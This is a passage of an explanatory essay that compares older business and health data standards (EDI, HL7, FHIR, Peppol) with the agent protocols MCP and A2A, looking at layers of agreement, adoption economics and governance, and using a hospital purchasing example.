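# What health and commerce data standards teach about protocols for AI agents that work across organizations

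## Data standards between firms and protocols between agents

A cross-firm data standard is a published agreement on how separate organizations format, interpret and exchange records. When a supermarket reorders milk, or a laboratory returns a blood test to a clinic, its computer usually sends a message that the other organization's computer can act on without anyone retyping it. American transport companies began exchanging shipping documents this way in the 1960s. Other industries followed with standards for orders, invoices, payments, medical images and patient records. Some became nearly universal in their field, while others split into versions that needed software to translate between them.

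Since 2024, technology companies have published agent protocols, which are sets of rules for how AI agents reach tools, data or other agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software or messaging other agents. The two best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other, including agents that belong to different firms. Their designers face many of the choices that designers of standards for purchase orders and medical records faced decades earlier, and the older standards provide a long record of how those choices turned out.

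### Four layers of agreement

Suppose a hospital wants to buy 40 boxes of infusion sets, the tubing that carries fluid from a bag into a patient's vein, at $90 a box. Before its computer can order them from a distributor's computer, the two firms have to agree on four things.

A buyer and a distributor need a common format so that the distributor's software can find the quantity and price in an order. In X12, the format most North American firms use for orders, a line of a purchase order starts with the characters PO1, followed by the line number, quantity, unit and price in fixed positions separated by asterisks, as in `PO1*1*40*BX*90`. Any program can check whether a message follows this format.

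Two firms also need to agree on what their messages mean. X12 uses the code BX for a box and CA for a case, but its code list does not specify how many boxes of a given product make up a case, or whether the two firms use the same catalog number for the same product. Standards writers call a message semantically ambiguous if its format is valid but two readers can interpret it differently.

The firms also have to agree on the sequence of steps and on what happens when one is missing. A purchase usually starts with an order, followed by a confirmation, a shipping notice, an invoice and then payment. The firms need to decide, for example, whether the distributor may ship before it confirms the order and whether an unanswered order lapses.

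Finally, firms that trade electronically commonly sign a trading partner agreement, a contract that sets when a message counts as received and who bears the loss if a message is garbled. In a large network, one set of contracts, called a trust framework, can bind every member to rules that go beyond the technical specification.

The layers can fail separately. Two firms can exchange correctly formatted orders for the wrong quantity, or understand each other completely but have no way to make the other side pay for a mistake. The layers also differ in how easy they are to check or enforce. Software can verify a format in milliseconds, but checking a unit requires a shared catalog or a person who knows the product, and enforcing a rule requires a court or a network operator with the power to fine or expel firms.

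### The older standards

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of business documents between computers in an agreed structure. Its two main families of formats are X12, which an American committee has maintained since 1979, and EDIFACT, a United Nations format from 1987 that is more common outside North America.

Card-network rules are contracts that companies such as Visa and Mastercard use to bind the banks on both sides of a card payment and, through those banks, the shops. Among other things, the rules set who bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge. Peppol, which began in 2008 as a European public purchasing project, is a set of specifications and a network for electronic invoices and orders. Each firm connects through a service provider that has signed the network's agreements.

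In health care, the standards body Health Level Seven (HL7) published version 2 of its messaging standard in the late 1980s to carry admissions, laboratory orders and test results between hospital systems. Version 2 leaves many fields optional. With version 3, which it began in the 1990s, HL7 tried to remove that looseness by deriving every message from one formal model of health information. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which HL7 first presented in May 2012, splits a patient record into "resources", such as a patient or a prescription, that software can request over the web. *HL7 FHIR*, the US government's introduction, reports that the standard grew from 49 resources in the first draft to 145 after four releases. DICOM, which radiologists and equipment makers published under that name in 1993, specifies both the file format for medical images and how scanners, archives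 and viewing stations exchange them.

These standards focus on different layers. X12 and HL7 version 2 specify format in great detail and leave the contracts to their users. The card networks' strength is their rules, which apply even when a shop has never dealt with the customer's bank. Peppol's documents cover all four layers.

### How an agent differs from a program that sends fixed messages

A conventional ordering system looks up an item in a table, copies the unit code next to it and sends the message its programmers specified. If the distributor's system receives a code that is missing from its own table, it rejects the order. An agent can interpret a request in ordinary language or in a form it has never met. It can also choose among suppliers, delivery dates and tools, and delegate part of the work to another agent, which may do the same. This makes agents useful where no one has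 agreed on the details in advance. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) gives the example of an agent adapting to a website's new layout, which a traditional data-collecting script would not do. But an agent may also guess at missing information where a fixed program would have stopped. Fixed programs make unit errors too, when someone loads the wrong code into the table, but they make the same error every time until a clerk notices and corrects the entry.

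### MCP: an agent and its tools

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A. Before MCP, as Rafael Granados explains in the foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a model without tools could only suggest steps for its user to carry out by hand, and it kept working without seeing the results. Under MCP, the owner of a database, calendar or ordering system runs a program called an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools. The agent's software fetches the list, the model picks a tool and supplies its arguments, and the server returns the result. In Granados's sample, the tool searches documents, and its only argument is the search phrase.

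A shared protocol reduces the number of connections that someone has to build. Without one, ten agent applications and fifty tools could need 500 separate adapters, one for each pairing. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the N × M problem in their overview of the field, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*. If each application and tool implements the same protocol, the total falls to 60.

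The MCP version of 28 July 2026 made every request self-contained. Previously, the agent's software and the server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID that the software had to repeat with each call. Now each request carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a busy server can answer it. The release also formalized a way to add optional functions as separately versioned extensions, which keeps the core protocol small.

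The hospital's purchasing agent would use MCP inside the hospital to look up the stock of infusion sets and the remaining budget. The agent can learn from a tool's description how to place an order. But as Xiong and colleagues point out, the description doesn't guarantee that the hospital has authorized a particular order, so the software hosting the agent has to check that separately.

### A2A: one agent and another

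Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, on 23 June that year, according to its *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The protocol lets agents work together without seeing each other's models, memory, tools or plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the term "opaque" for such agents. This opacity suits competing firms, which would not open their systems to one another, but Xiong and colleagues say it also makes errors harder to diagnose and blame harder to assign.

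Companies already use A2A to connect agents across firms. Huawei made it the protocol between Celia, its phone assistant, and the agents inside other companies' apps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to phone makers' assistants this way, which lets users start a call or send a message through the assistant.

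The hospital has told its purchasing agent to buy 40 boxes of infusion sets at $90 each, $3,600 in all, and lets it spend up to $40,000 a month. The hospital is the agent's principal, the person or organization an agent acts for. The distributor is the counterparty, the other organization in the exchange. Its sales agent arranges deliveries with a carrier's agent.

**Discovery.** The purchasing agent first fetches the distributor's agent card, a small structured text file at a fixed path on the distributor's web domain. It could also find the card in a registry, which is a catalog of agents, or use an address that hospital staff had entered. The card gives the agent's name, a description, its network addresses, the kinds of input and output it handles and the credentials a caller must present.

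An A2A agent's card also lists its skills, each with a plain-language description, tags and, optionally, sample requests. A calling agent reads these to decide whether to send work, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, therefore compares the samples to product copy. A2A has no code list for skills, as X12 does for units such as BX (box) and CA (case). If the distributor's card offers "ordering of medical disposables", the hospital's agent has to judge whether that includes infusion sets.

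The purchasing agent obtains credentials outside the protocol and sends a message with one or more parts, each holding text, the contents of a file, a link to a file or structured data. The distributor's agent may simply reply, which is enough for a question about price. For an order, it would normally open a task, which is a unit of work with an identifier that the distributor's side generates.

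The task then moves through a fixed set of states. It can be "submitted" or "working", and it can pause in "input required" when the agent needs more information or in "auth required" when the agent needs an authorization it does not have. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or, if the agent decides not to do the work, "rejected". A ninth value, "unspecified", means the state is unknown.

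In one of the specification's examples, a customer asks an agent to book a flight. The agent pauses the task by setting it to "input required" and asks for the departure and destination cities. The customer's reply carries the same task identifier so that the work can resume. The distributor's agent could ask in the same way whether the hospital means boxes or cases, but only if it recognizes that the unit is unclear.

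While the hospital's task is marked "working", the distributor's agent acts as a client to the carrier's agent. It fetches the carrier's agent card, sends a message and gets back a second task, for the truck. The purchasing agent follows only the first task. It can check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open to receive updates as they occur, or register an address where the distributor's agent sends notices. By default, the initial call does not return until the task ends or pauses, which Ghumare calls sensible for a five-second answer and bad for a twenty-minute job. A2A does not require the distributor's agent to mention the carrier in any of these updates.

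When the work is done, the distributor's agent returns an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. Here the artifact is an order confirmation with a total and a delivery date. The specification separates artifacts from messages because an agent need not store every message in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some. Developers therefore must not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

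### What version 1.0 added

The A2A project froze version 1.0, its first stable specification, on 12 March 2026. An agent can now offer the same functions over three technical channels and list them on its card in order of preference, with the protocol version each one supports. The caller takes the first entry it can use. One network address can serve agents for many separate customers. Card owners can sign their cards cryptographically, so that a caller can detect a forgery. A new operation lists tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, notes that without this operation, a client that lost its task identifiers had lost the work.

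The release also broke older software. It renamed every task state and method, and it dropped a label that earlier programs used to tell a text part from a file part. A call that doesn't name a version is treated as version 0.3, and it returns an error if the other agent supports only 1.0. Agents can avoid this by listing both versions on their cards. The JavaScript developer toolkit reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification. That is quick for hospital software, but long enough for a distributor and a carrier to end up on different versions.

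### Which layers A2A leaves open

The hospital receives 40 cases of ten boxes each, with an invoice for $36,000. The total is correct for 400 boxes at $90 each. If the hospital has spent no more than $4,000 that month, the invoice also fits under the agent's $40,000 limit. Every message in the exchange could have followed A2A exactly.

A distributor's agent can misread an order that has fields for the item, the quantity (40) and the price ($90) but none for the unit. If its warehouse ships the product by the case, the agent may read the 40 as cases and the $90 as the price of each box inside them. It then asks the carrier's agent to move 40 cases, and because that request is clear, the carrier moves them.

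A2A specifies the format of such an exchange in detail, including how to write dates, but it defines the meaning of only its own terms. Two agents that follow it will agree on what "completed" implies for a task, but the structured data inside a message can be any value that the JSON text format allows. Sending a template with the request doesn't settle what the data means. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for its open support tickets and attaches a template with two text fields, a ticket number and a description. The template constrains the structure of the answer but doesn't define which tickets count as open. Similarly, an order template with a numeric field called "quantity" would accept the hospital's 40 under either reading.

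The A2A project's own announcement, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), credits the protocol with "a common semantic model". But it also quotes Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer, who calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and places richer semantics among the work still to do. Muscariello's description fits the hospital's case better, because the agents share a model of tasks, and the error concerned tubing.

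A2A only partly specifies the order of steps. Its states describe the progress of any piece of work, and none is specific to a purchase, such as a quotation, confirmation, shipping notice or invoice. If the purchasing agent's connection drops and it sends its order again, the distributor's agent may recognize the duplicate by the message's identifier, but the specification does not require it to. A client can request cancellation, but the request may not succeed, and a completed task cannot be canceled. If the distributor's agent marks the task as completed once it has confirmed the order, the hospital will have to deal with the surplus 360 boxes some other way.

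The layer of binding rules is almost entirely absent. Each agent must verify who or what is sending a message and check what that sender is allowed to do, but the agent's owner decides what the check involves. Who pays for the extra boxes, who collects them and how long the distributor must keep a record of the order are left to a contract outside the protocol. Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company, reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the sources of an answer for a second person to check it. Eon's engineers would nevertheless choose A2A again.

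The specification offers a way to fill some of these gaps. Anyone can publish an extension, a set of additional typed fields with its own identifier, and agents list the extensions they support on their cards. A trade body for medical suppliers could write one for orders, with a compulsory unit code and the number of boxes in a case. Separate payment protocols already work alongside A2A in a similar way. But an agent that does not support the requested version of an extension should normally ignore it and continue, so a distributor's agent could ignore the hospital's unit code without returning an error. Only the agent that receives the order can declare an extension compulsory, on its card. Otherwise, the hospital has to protect itself by reading the card first and refusing to buy from distributors whose agents do not list the extension, but that is practical only once enough distributors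 do.

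## Why firms adopt a shared standard

Distributors have little reason to adopt a unit-code extension until enough hospitals insist on it. Every cross-firm data standard starts with this problem, because its value to a firm depends on how many of the firm's partners also use it.

### Three senses of success

People who call a standard a success may mean that many firms have announced support for it, that many firms use it to exchange live messages, or that a receiver's system can act on the records it gets without custom work for each sender.

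A standard can win support, and even wide use, without getting information where people need it. A software company can announce support at almost no cost and never ship anything. American hospitals have gone much further with electronic records, and many of their systems exchange HL7 messages every day. Yet Vreeman (2025), who oversees standards development at HL7, wrote in *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* that too often "people still move faster and further than their health information". Conversely, two firms that have traded for twenty years may exchange usable records in a private format.

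Announced support for a standard is easier to measure than its use or whether records arrive usable, because supporters publish the list themselves. Use can be measured directly from message volumes and roughly from software downloads. Checking whether records arrive usable requires asking the receivers or counting the messages their staff had to correct by hand.

### What a standard saves

Suppose 50 firms all trade with one another and each pair builds its own connection. Each firm has 49 partners, and each connection serves two firms, so they need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 connections. If every firm instead builds one connection to a shared standard, they need 50. The gap widens as the group grows. A group of 100 firms would need 4,950 pairwise connections, or 100 connections to a shared standard.

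Real savings are smaller, partly because few firms trade with everyone. If each of the 50 firms has six partners, they need 150 paired connections, still three times the 50 needed with a shared standard. The calculation also assumes that firms can use the records they receive without further agreement. Suppose each of the 1,225 pairs still has to settle what counts as a case or whose catalog numbers to use, and that this takes a fifth of the work of a custom connection. The shared standard then takes as much work as 295 connections (50 + 245).

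### Why firms wait

Even if a standard would save a group of firms a lot of money, that may not give any single firm enough reason to join. Suppose joining costs a firm $40,000. The firm gains $10,000 even if no partner joins, perhaps because it tidies up its own records in the process, and another $2,000 for each partner that has already joined.

| Partners already using the standard | Benefit of joining | Cost | Net gain |
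|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 15 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 16 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| 49 | 108 | 40 | 68 |

Suppose 50 firms could adopt a shared standard. Adopting it costs a firm 30, and the firm gains 2 for every other firm that adopts. The first firm to adopt would lose 30, and no firm comes out ahead until more than 15 others have adopted, so they all wait. If all 50 adopted, each would have a net gain of 68, or 3,400 in total. The firms can stay stuck for years even though none of them is making a mistake.

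Firms can break the deadlock by joining as a group. If 17 firms join on the same day, each has 16 partners and gains 2, and an eighteenth firm then gains 4 by joining. A firm may also join first if it believes 16 partners are about to follow. Firms announce support partly to create that belief, but an announcement costs so much less than joining that it is weak evidence the firm will pay the 40.

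Rival standards make the wait longer. If the 50 firms split evenly between two incompatible standards, each firm has 24 partners and gains 18 instead of 68. If they split evenly among four, no firm has more than 12 partners, and every firm that joined loses money. Agent protocols are at some risk of this kind of split. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists more than half a dozen protocols, three of which share the abbreviation ACP, and quotes David Mooter of the research firm Forrester calling the situation a "land grab". One of the three, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in August 2025, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*.

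Unlike in the example, real firms differ and some partners are more valuable than others, which gives a powerful customer or a government a way to encourage adoption.

### A dominant buyer: Chrysler

If one customer is worth 35 to a supplier instead of 2, the supplier will join for that customer alone, because 10 + 35 exceeds 40. Chrysler was such a customer, and it required suppliers to its assembly centers to use EDI.

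*Business Value of Information Technology* (Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur, 1995) estimated what Chrysler saved by exchanging information with suppliers electronically. It used a decade of performance data from assembly centers, adjusted for vehicle mix and volume, parts complexity, model and the number of engineering changes. Better exchange of information with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Including savings from preparing and sending documents electronically, the total was more than $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year.

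Savings of this size give a large buyer reason to push a standard on its suppliers. But the $220 million is Chrysler's saving, not the whole supply chain's, and the suppliers had to equip themselves to send and receive the messages. A small supplier that prints out each electronic order and types it into its own system has met Chrysler's condition but gained little except keeping the customer. The estimate also comes from one company over ten years in which other things changed. The researchers adjusted for production complexity, but an unrelated improvement, such as better inventory management at the plants, could still account for part of the $60.

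### Public money: hospital records under HITECH

A government can pay firms to go first. In the example of the 50 firms, a government that could bargain with them one at a time would pay a little over 30 to the first, 28 to the second and so on down to 2 for the fifteenth, about 240 in all. The other 35 would then join unpaid. A program that offers every firm the same payment has to offer what the first firm needs, about 1,500 in all. Much of that money goes to firms that would have joined unpaid once the first fifteen had.

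The US Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (HITECH) used federal tax money to pay acute care hospitals, as a class, to adopt electronic health records. The hospitals' trade association, AHA (2017), puts the cost of the whole program, including payments to other care providers, at $27 billion. Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* gives about $21 billion for the acute care hospitals.

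Some critics argued that hospitals would have bought the systems without the payments. Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard tested this in 2017 with eight years of data from the association's annual survey, comparing eligible hospitals with those the act left out. Before the payments began, the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. Afterward it rose by 14.2 points a year, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 points to 3.3. The difference between the two groups' increases, about 8 points a year, is the estimated effect of the payments. Adler-Milstein said in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* that the effect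 was particularly strong in for-profit hospitals.

The comparison group makes this much better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, because anything that affected both groups equally, such as cheaper computers, isn't counted in the 8 points. But the method assumes that adoption would have sped up by the same amount in both groups without the payments. Eligible hospitals were already adopting faster, and new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so some of their acceleration might have happened anyway.

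The result is also weaker evidence about shared standards than it first seems. Adler-Milstein and Jha measured whether a hospital had an electronic record system, not whether other hospitals could read its records, and some certified systems could not exchange them. Each hospital also gained a good deal from using electronic records internally. Usable exchange is harder to buy than systems that are useful on their own, because it depends on what both sides do after the payment.

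### A legal requirement: HIPAA

A government can also make staying out more expensive than joining. In the 50-firm example, any penalty above 30 would make even the first firm join, and a common deadline would remove the reason to wait for the others. The firms bear the cost of joining unless the government also pays.

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to rules of this kind. They require health insurers, and any doctor or hospital that bills them electronically, to use formats that the government names, mostly X12's. The government did not offer payments like HITECH's, so insurers and care providers paid for the conversion themselves. A doctor who billed only on paper did not have to use the formats, so a requirement like this can settle which format electronic claims take without making every claim electronic.

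It is hard to say how much HIPAA contributed to the spread of electronic claims. Its rules bound the whole industry at about the same time, so there is no similar group of exempt insurers to compare against. Governments have since imposed comparable requirements for Peppol invoices and open banking. Sometimes these apply to only part of a market, which makes their effects easier to judge.

### Announced support for agent protocols, and their use

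Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, and a year later the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporters. The count has barely changed since July 2025, when *MCP vs A2A in 2026* says it reached 150. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) gave the same figure in late August 2026. The list includes consultancies such as McKinsey and BCG, whose support may mean advising clients about A2A instead of running agents that use it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organizations in October, but membership is even weaker evidence of support for A2A because the foundation also hosts MCP and other projects.

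These counts are a poor guide to how widely a protocol is used. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared agent protocols by their GitHub stars (developers' bookmarks), package downloads and rate of code changes as of 19 November 2026. The heavily announced specifications were often not the widely used ones. Edwards runs two digital identity companies and so has an interest in which identity protocols succeed, but anyone can look up the underlying figures.

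Edwards also found that developers have largely converged on MCP and A2A, using them for different jobs. MCP is used far more than A2A. The website veda.ng counted 328 million downloads of MCP's main Python package in the 30 days to 9 August 2026, about 23 times the 14 million for A2A's. MCP has kept growing. Its Python and JavaScript packages together had about 656 million downloads in the 30 days to mid-November, according to the latest update of *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and the official registry listed 64,935 servers.

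Downloads overstate deliberate use, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, and a developer who installs a popular agent toolkit may get MCP's package along with it. Downloads also miss some use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match download data to only about a fifth of 19,388 MCP servers, and people can use a remotely hosted server without downloading it. Registry listings can also overstate use. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that some listed servers timed out or returned errors when called.

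Code repositories give firmer evidence of how MCP is used. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) found 148,919 GitHub repositories that mention it. They kept the 33,319 that had recent activity, working code and at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. An AI model classified the 28,325 of these with enough English documentation and labelled 93.7% as using MCP to build something, rather than studying, extending or securing the protocol. Half of the 33,319 date from the first six months of 2026.

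The equivalent test for A2A is whether a stranger's agent can find an agent to talk to. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for agent cards at the standard path on 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones, fewer than one per 100,000 domains. In August, veda.ng checked 28 of the largest consumer and business sites and found none. Between 12 and 14 of those sites published llms.txt, a plain text file that helps language models read a site, although no major AI company had formally backed it. Publishing that file takes almost no work. An agent card advertises a working agent that strangers can call and perhaps trick into revealing data, so it needs the kind of security review that a product launch gets.

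Neither search covered agents that firms connect privately, which may well be the majority. Huawei's phone assistant, for example, reaches other companies' apps through A2A without those companies having to advertise them publicly. So the 310 cards show that A2A has hardly begun to work as an open directory, but they don't measure how much firms use it with partners they already know.

MCP is useful to a firm even if no other firm adopts it, which helps explain why it is so far ahead. A developer who uses it to connect an agent to the company's own database benefits at once. If adopting a standard alone is worth 50 to a firm and costs 40, the firm has no reason to wait for others. By contrast, publishing an agent for other firms to call yields very little until their agents call it. For the same reason, it makes sense for a company to use A2A internally first. Eon, the cloud data company,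 put three of its own specialist agents behind A2A so that its engineers would not have to write a separate interface for each. MCP also competes with A2A for some of the work between firms, since a company can let a partner's agent call its MCP server. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries.

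Platforms are already applying two remedies to A2A. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support into their cloud services, which lowers the cost of joining for their customers. If that cost fell below 10 in the example, every firm would join without waiting for partners. Phone makers are closer to Chrysler's position, because app developers who want to reach users of the phone's assistant have to support its protocol and pay for the work themselves.

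There is much less evidence about whether records arrive in a usable form. Firms tend to fill gaps like the missing identity that Eon's engineers reported in A2A with custom work. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official MCP servers. Nearly all of the servers' tools were thin wrappers around an existing web service, and they exposed a median of only 19% of that service's operations. An agent can connect to such a server and still be unable to do what its principal asked.

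### What a few cases can prove

Researchers mostly study standards that survived. When firms abandon one, the committee dissolves, the software disappears, and few people write up the result. A feature that successes and failures share can therefore look like a cause of success. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempted standards succeeded, and that 8 of those 10 had a dominant buyer behind them. If 72 of the 90 failures also had one, then attempts succeeded 10% of the time with or without a dominant buyer. Nobody can do this calculation for EDI, because nobody has a list of the failures.

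This is a reason to distrust forecasts such as the one in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, which predicts how this contest will end from a "consistent pattern" in earlier protocol contests. Past contests also differ from the current one in overlapping ways. MCP came out more than four months before A2A, solves a problem that firms have on their own, and does a different kind of job from A2A. Any of these could explain its lead, and one contest is not enough to separate their effects. Of the three American cases, only HITECH has a comparison group, and it concerned record systems, which are less like A2A than EDI is.

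A few cases can refute general claims about adoption, though they can't show how likely A2A is to spread. Chrysler's case shows that a standard can spread between firms without government funding or a mandate. American hospitals show that electronic records can become widespread without traveling with the patient.

Future researchers should have better evidence about agent protocols than researchers now have about EDI, because some failures now leave public traces. The repositories that Chidambaram and colleagues filtered out still exist, as do download counts for packages developers no longer use. But failed connections between two firms' private systems will still be hard to find.

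## Who writes and changes the standard

If a group of hospitals wants every order between agents to carry a unit code, so that no distributor ships 40 cases to a customer who wanted 40 boxes, it can draft the rule in an afternoon. Getting the rule into a protocol that distributors follow depends on who may propose a change, who votes on it and who can make distributors comply.

People use "governance" to mean both control over the text of a standard and the rules that a standard lets its users express and enforce among themselves, such as a rule that a person must approve any order above $5,000. A standard can do well on one and badly on the other. Shops have no vote on Visa's rules, yet those rules settle disputes between shops and customers who have never met. An open committee that gives everyone a vote can still publish a format with no way to state the $5,000 rule.

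### Five powers over a text

Standards bodies differ in how they divide five powers. A committee gives up little by letting anyone propose changes, and many now do. Voting is more restricted. Some bodies give votes to companies and others to individuals, but either way the people who take part are mostly those whose employers pay for their time. A software vendor can justify an engineer's week on a committee more easily than a clinic can, so vendors often outnumber users.

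Ownership of a standard involves both patents and the standard's name. A firm that helps write a standard may hold a patent on a technique the standard uses, and could ask for royalties once other firms depend on the standard. Many standards bodies therefore make participants promise in advance to license such patents, often for free, but the promise binds only participants. The owner of the name decides who may use it. A dissatisfied group can copy and alter an openly licensed standard, but has to publish its version under another name and persuade people to switch.

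Someone also has to pay for editors, meetings and test events. A body that covers these costs by selling its documents gives small developers a reason to use something else.

A government or a large buyer, rather than the committee that writes a standard, usually has the power to make firms adopt it. For example, Chrysler made its suppliers use EDI without controlling the X12 committee.

### One model or many small parts: HL7 version 3 and FHIR

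HL7's volunteers built the Reference Information Model, the single model behind version 3, on a few very general classes. One class, Act, covers anything that someone does or intends to do. A blood test that a doctor orders and one that a laboratory has finished are both Acts, and a "mood" code distinguishes them. To produce a message format, modelers narrowed the model to one area of medicine, then to one kind of exchange, and generated the format from the result.

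The method removed much of version 2's looseness, but a developer who wanted to send a laboratory result had to learn the model before reading the message. Version 3 messages were also incompatible with version 2, so a hospital with working interfaces would have had to replace them to get mostly what it already had. National health programs in England, Canada and the Netherlands built on version 3, and American hospitals use a document format that HL7 derived from the same model. But few hospitals elsewhere replaced their version 2 messages.

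In 2011 Grahame Grieve, an Australian developer and longtime HL7 volunteer, posted a draft of an alternative online. HL7 adopted the draft, and it became FHIR. Grieve started from the data that software commonly requests and gave each resource its own short page with examples. As a rule of thumb, a resource includes a data element only if about 80% of existing systems already handle it, and other elements go into extensions. The editors could therefore publish a usable patient resource without first agreeing on a general model of health information.

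FHIR's editors also tested drafts as they went. Since 2012, HL7 has held connectathons, where developers try to exchange records using their own software and the failures are reported to the editors. HL7 ties a resource's official maturity level to this kind of evidence. Level 2 requires that at least three independently developed systems have exchanged the resource successfully, and level 5 requires five independent systems in live use, in more than one country. HL7 had long kept its standards for paying members, but anyone could download the FHIR drafts for free.

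HL7 members voted on both version 3 and FHIR. The difference was that with FHIR, an outsider with a working program could show a committee its mistake. Agent protocol developers have taken up the same idea. One heading in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* is "Standards should be built on working implementations".

The way HL7 developed FHIR only partly explains its spread, though. When FHIR arrived, most programmers already knew the web techniques it borrowed. In 2020, the US government also issued a rule requiring sellers of certified record systems to offer a FHIR interface by the end of 2022.

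### Consortia without the power to oblige

Electronics companies founded RosettaNet in 1998 to standardize whole exchanges, whereas X12 mainly standardized documents. For a purchase order, RosettaNet specified the messages and required the seller's system to acknowledge receipt within two hours and the seller to answer within a day. Large chip and computer makers used it with each other. Small suppliers had much less reason to use it, because they had to buy and configure special software to serve perhaps one or two such customers. RosettaNet never became a general standard for other industries.

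ebXML was more ambitious. The United Nations body behind EDIFACT and OASIS, a software industry consortium, wrote it between 1999 and 2001 for firms of any size in any trade. It covered messages, business processes, company profiles, agreements between partners and a registry to hold them. Few firms implemented the whole set, and a firm gained little from its profile until other firms looked for it. But parts of ebXML survived. Peppol's access points exchange documents using a narrowed version of its messaging specification, and the invoice format that Peppol uses grew out of its method for defining data elements.

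In 2000, IBM, Microsoft and the software company Ariba announced UDDI, a public directory in which firms would list their web services so that other firms' software could find and call them. It is the closest predecessor of today's agent registries. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public directory in January 2006. Anyone could add an entry, but no one was responsible for checking that the listed service worked, and companies kept choosing suppliers by talking to them.

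A successor to UDDI for agents could favor the companies that control it. Staff at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote Agentic Resource Discovery, a new specification for finding agents and tools, which came out in summer 2026. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how services are found can influence which ones are easy to find. A directory needs an editor to keep it from filling up with dead entries, but an editor that also sells agents has a reason to rank its own first.

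American mortgage lenders came closer to success. In 1999 their trade association set up a body called MISMO to write a shared data standard for loans. Lynne Markus and colleagues (2006) studied it in *Industry-Wide Information Systems Standardization as Collective Action* and found two linked problems. Firms have to help write a standard that competitors will use for free, and then enough firms have to adopt it. Solving the first problem can leave the second unsolved, because a group small enough to agree quickly may leave out firms whose adoption matters.

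Markus and colleagues argue that an industry's data standard can't be split among rival camps, as standards for technology products often are. Lenders have to take part because they know what the data mean, and software vendors because many small lenders use whatever their vendor supplies. The rules on fees, votes and intellectual property that bring both groups in therefore also affect whether the standard spreads. The study covers a single case, the American mortgage industry, and appeared before the standard's biggest push. MISMO could not require anyone to use its standard, but in 2012 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, began requiring lenders to deliver loan data in a format based on it.

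### Peppol: a network that can expel members

A document in Peppol passes through four parties. To send an order to a distributor, a hospital first gives it to its own service provider, which runs an access point. The provider looks up the distributor's identifier in a shared directory, which lists the kinds of document the distributor accepts and the address of its access point. The hospital's access point sends the order to that address, and the distributor's provider passes it on to the distributor. The hospital and distributor don't need to use the same provider.

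OpenPeppol, a nonprofit association, signs an agreement with a national authority, which is often a government agency. The authority signs one with each service provider in its territory, and the hospital has a contract with its own provider. The agreements give every provider the same duties on matters such as security and service levels, so the hospital's provider can rely on the distributor's provider without having negotiated with it.

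OpenPeppol enforces these agreements with digital certificates, files that let one computer prove its identity to another. It issues them only to providers that have signed the agreement and passed its tests. Access points accept documents only from holders of a valid certificate. If a provider breaks the rules, OpenPeppol can revoke its certificate, which stops its messages from getting through. The certificate identifies the provider but not the hospital, so the network relies on the provider to know its own customers.

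In A2A, an agent's owner can sign its card, but no organization decides whose signatures count, and no one can expel a fraudulent agent because A2A has no membership.

Governments make firms join Peppol, which OpenPeppol itself can't do. They first required suppliers to invoice public bodies electronically, and more recently extended the requirement to trade between firms. Since January 2026, Belgian businesses have had to send each other structured electronic invoices, with Peppol as the default route.

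### Open banking with and without a common specification

The European Union's 2015 payment services directive required banks to give licensed outside firms, such as budgeting apps, access to customers' accounts when the customer agrees. Britain, then still a member, wrote this requirement into its own law. Britain and the EU differed in whether anyone told the banks how to provide this access.

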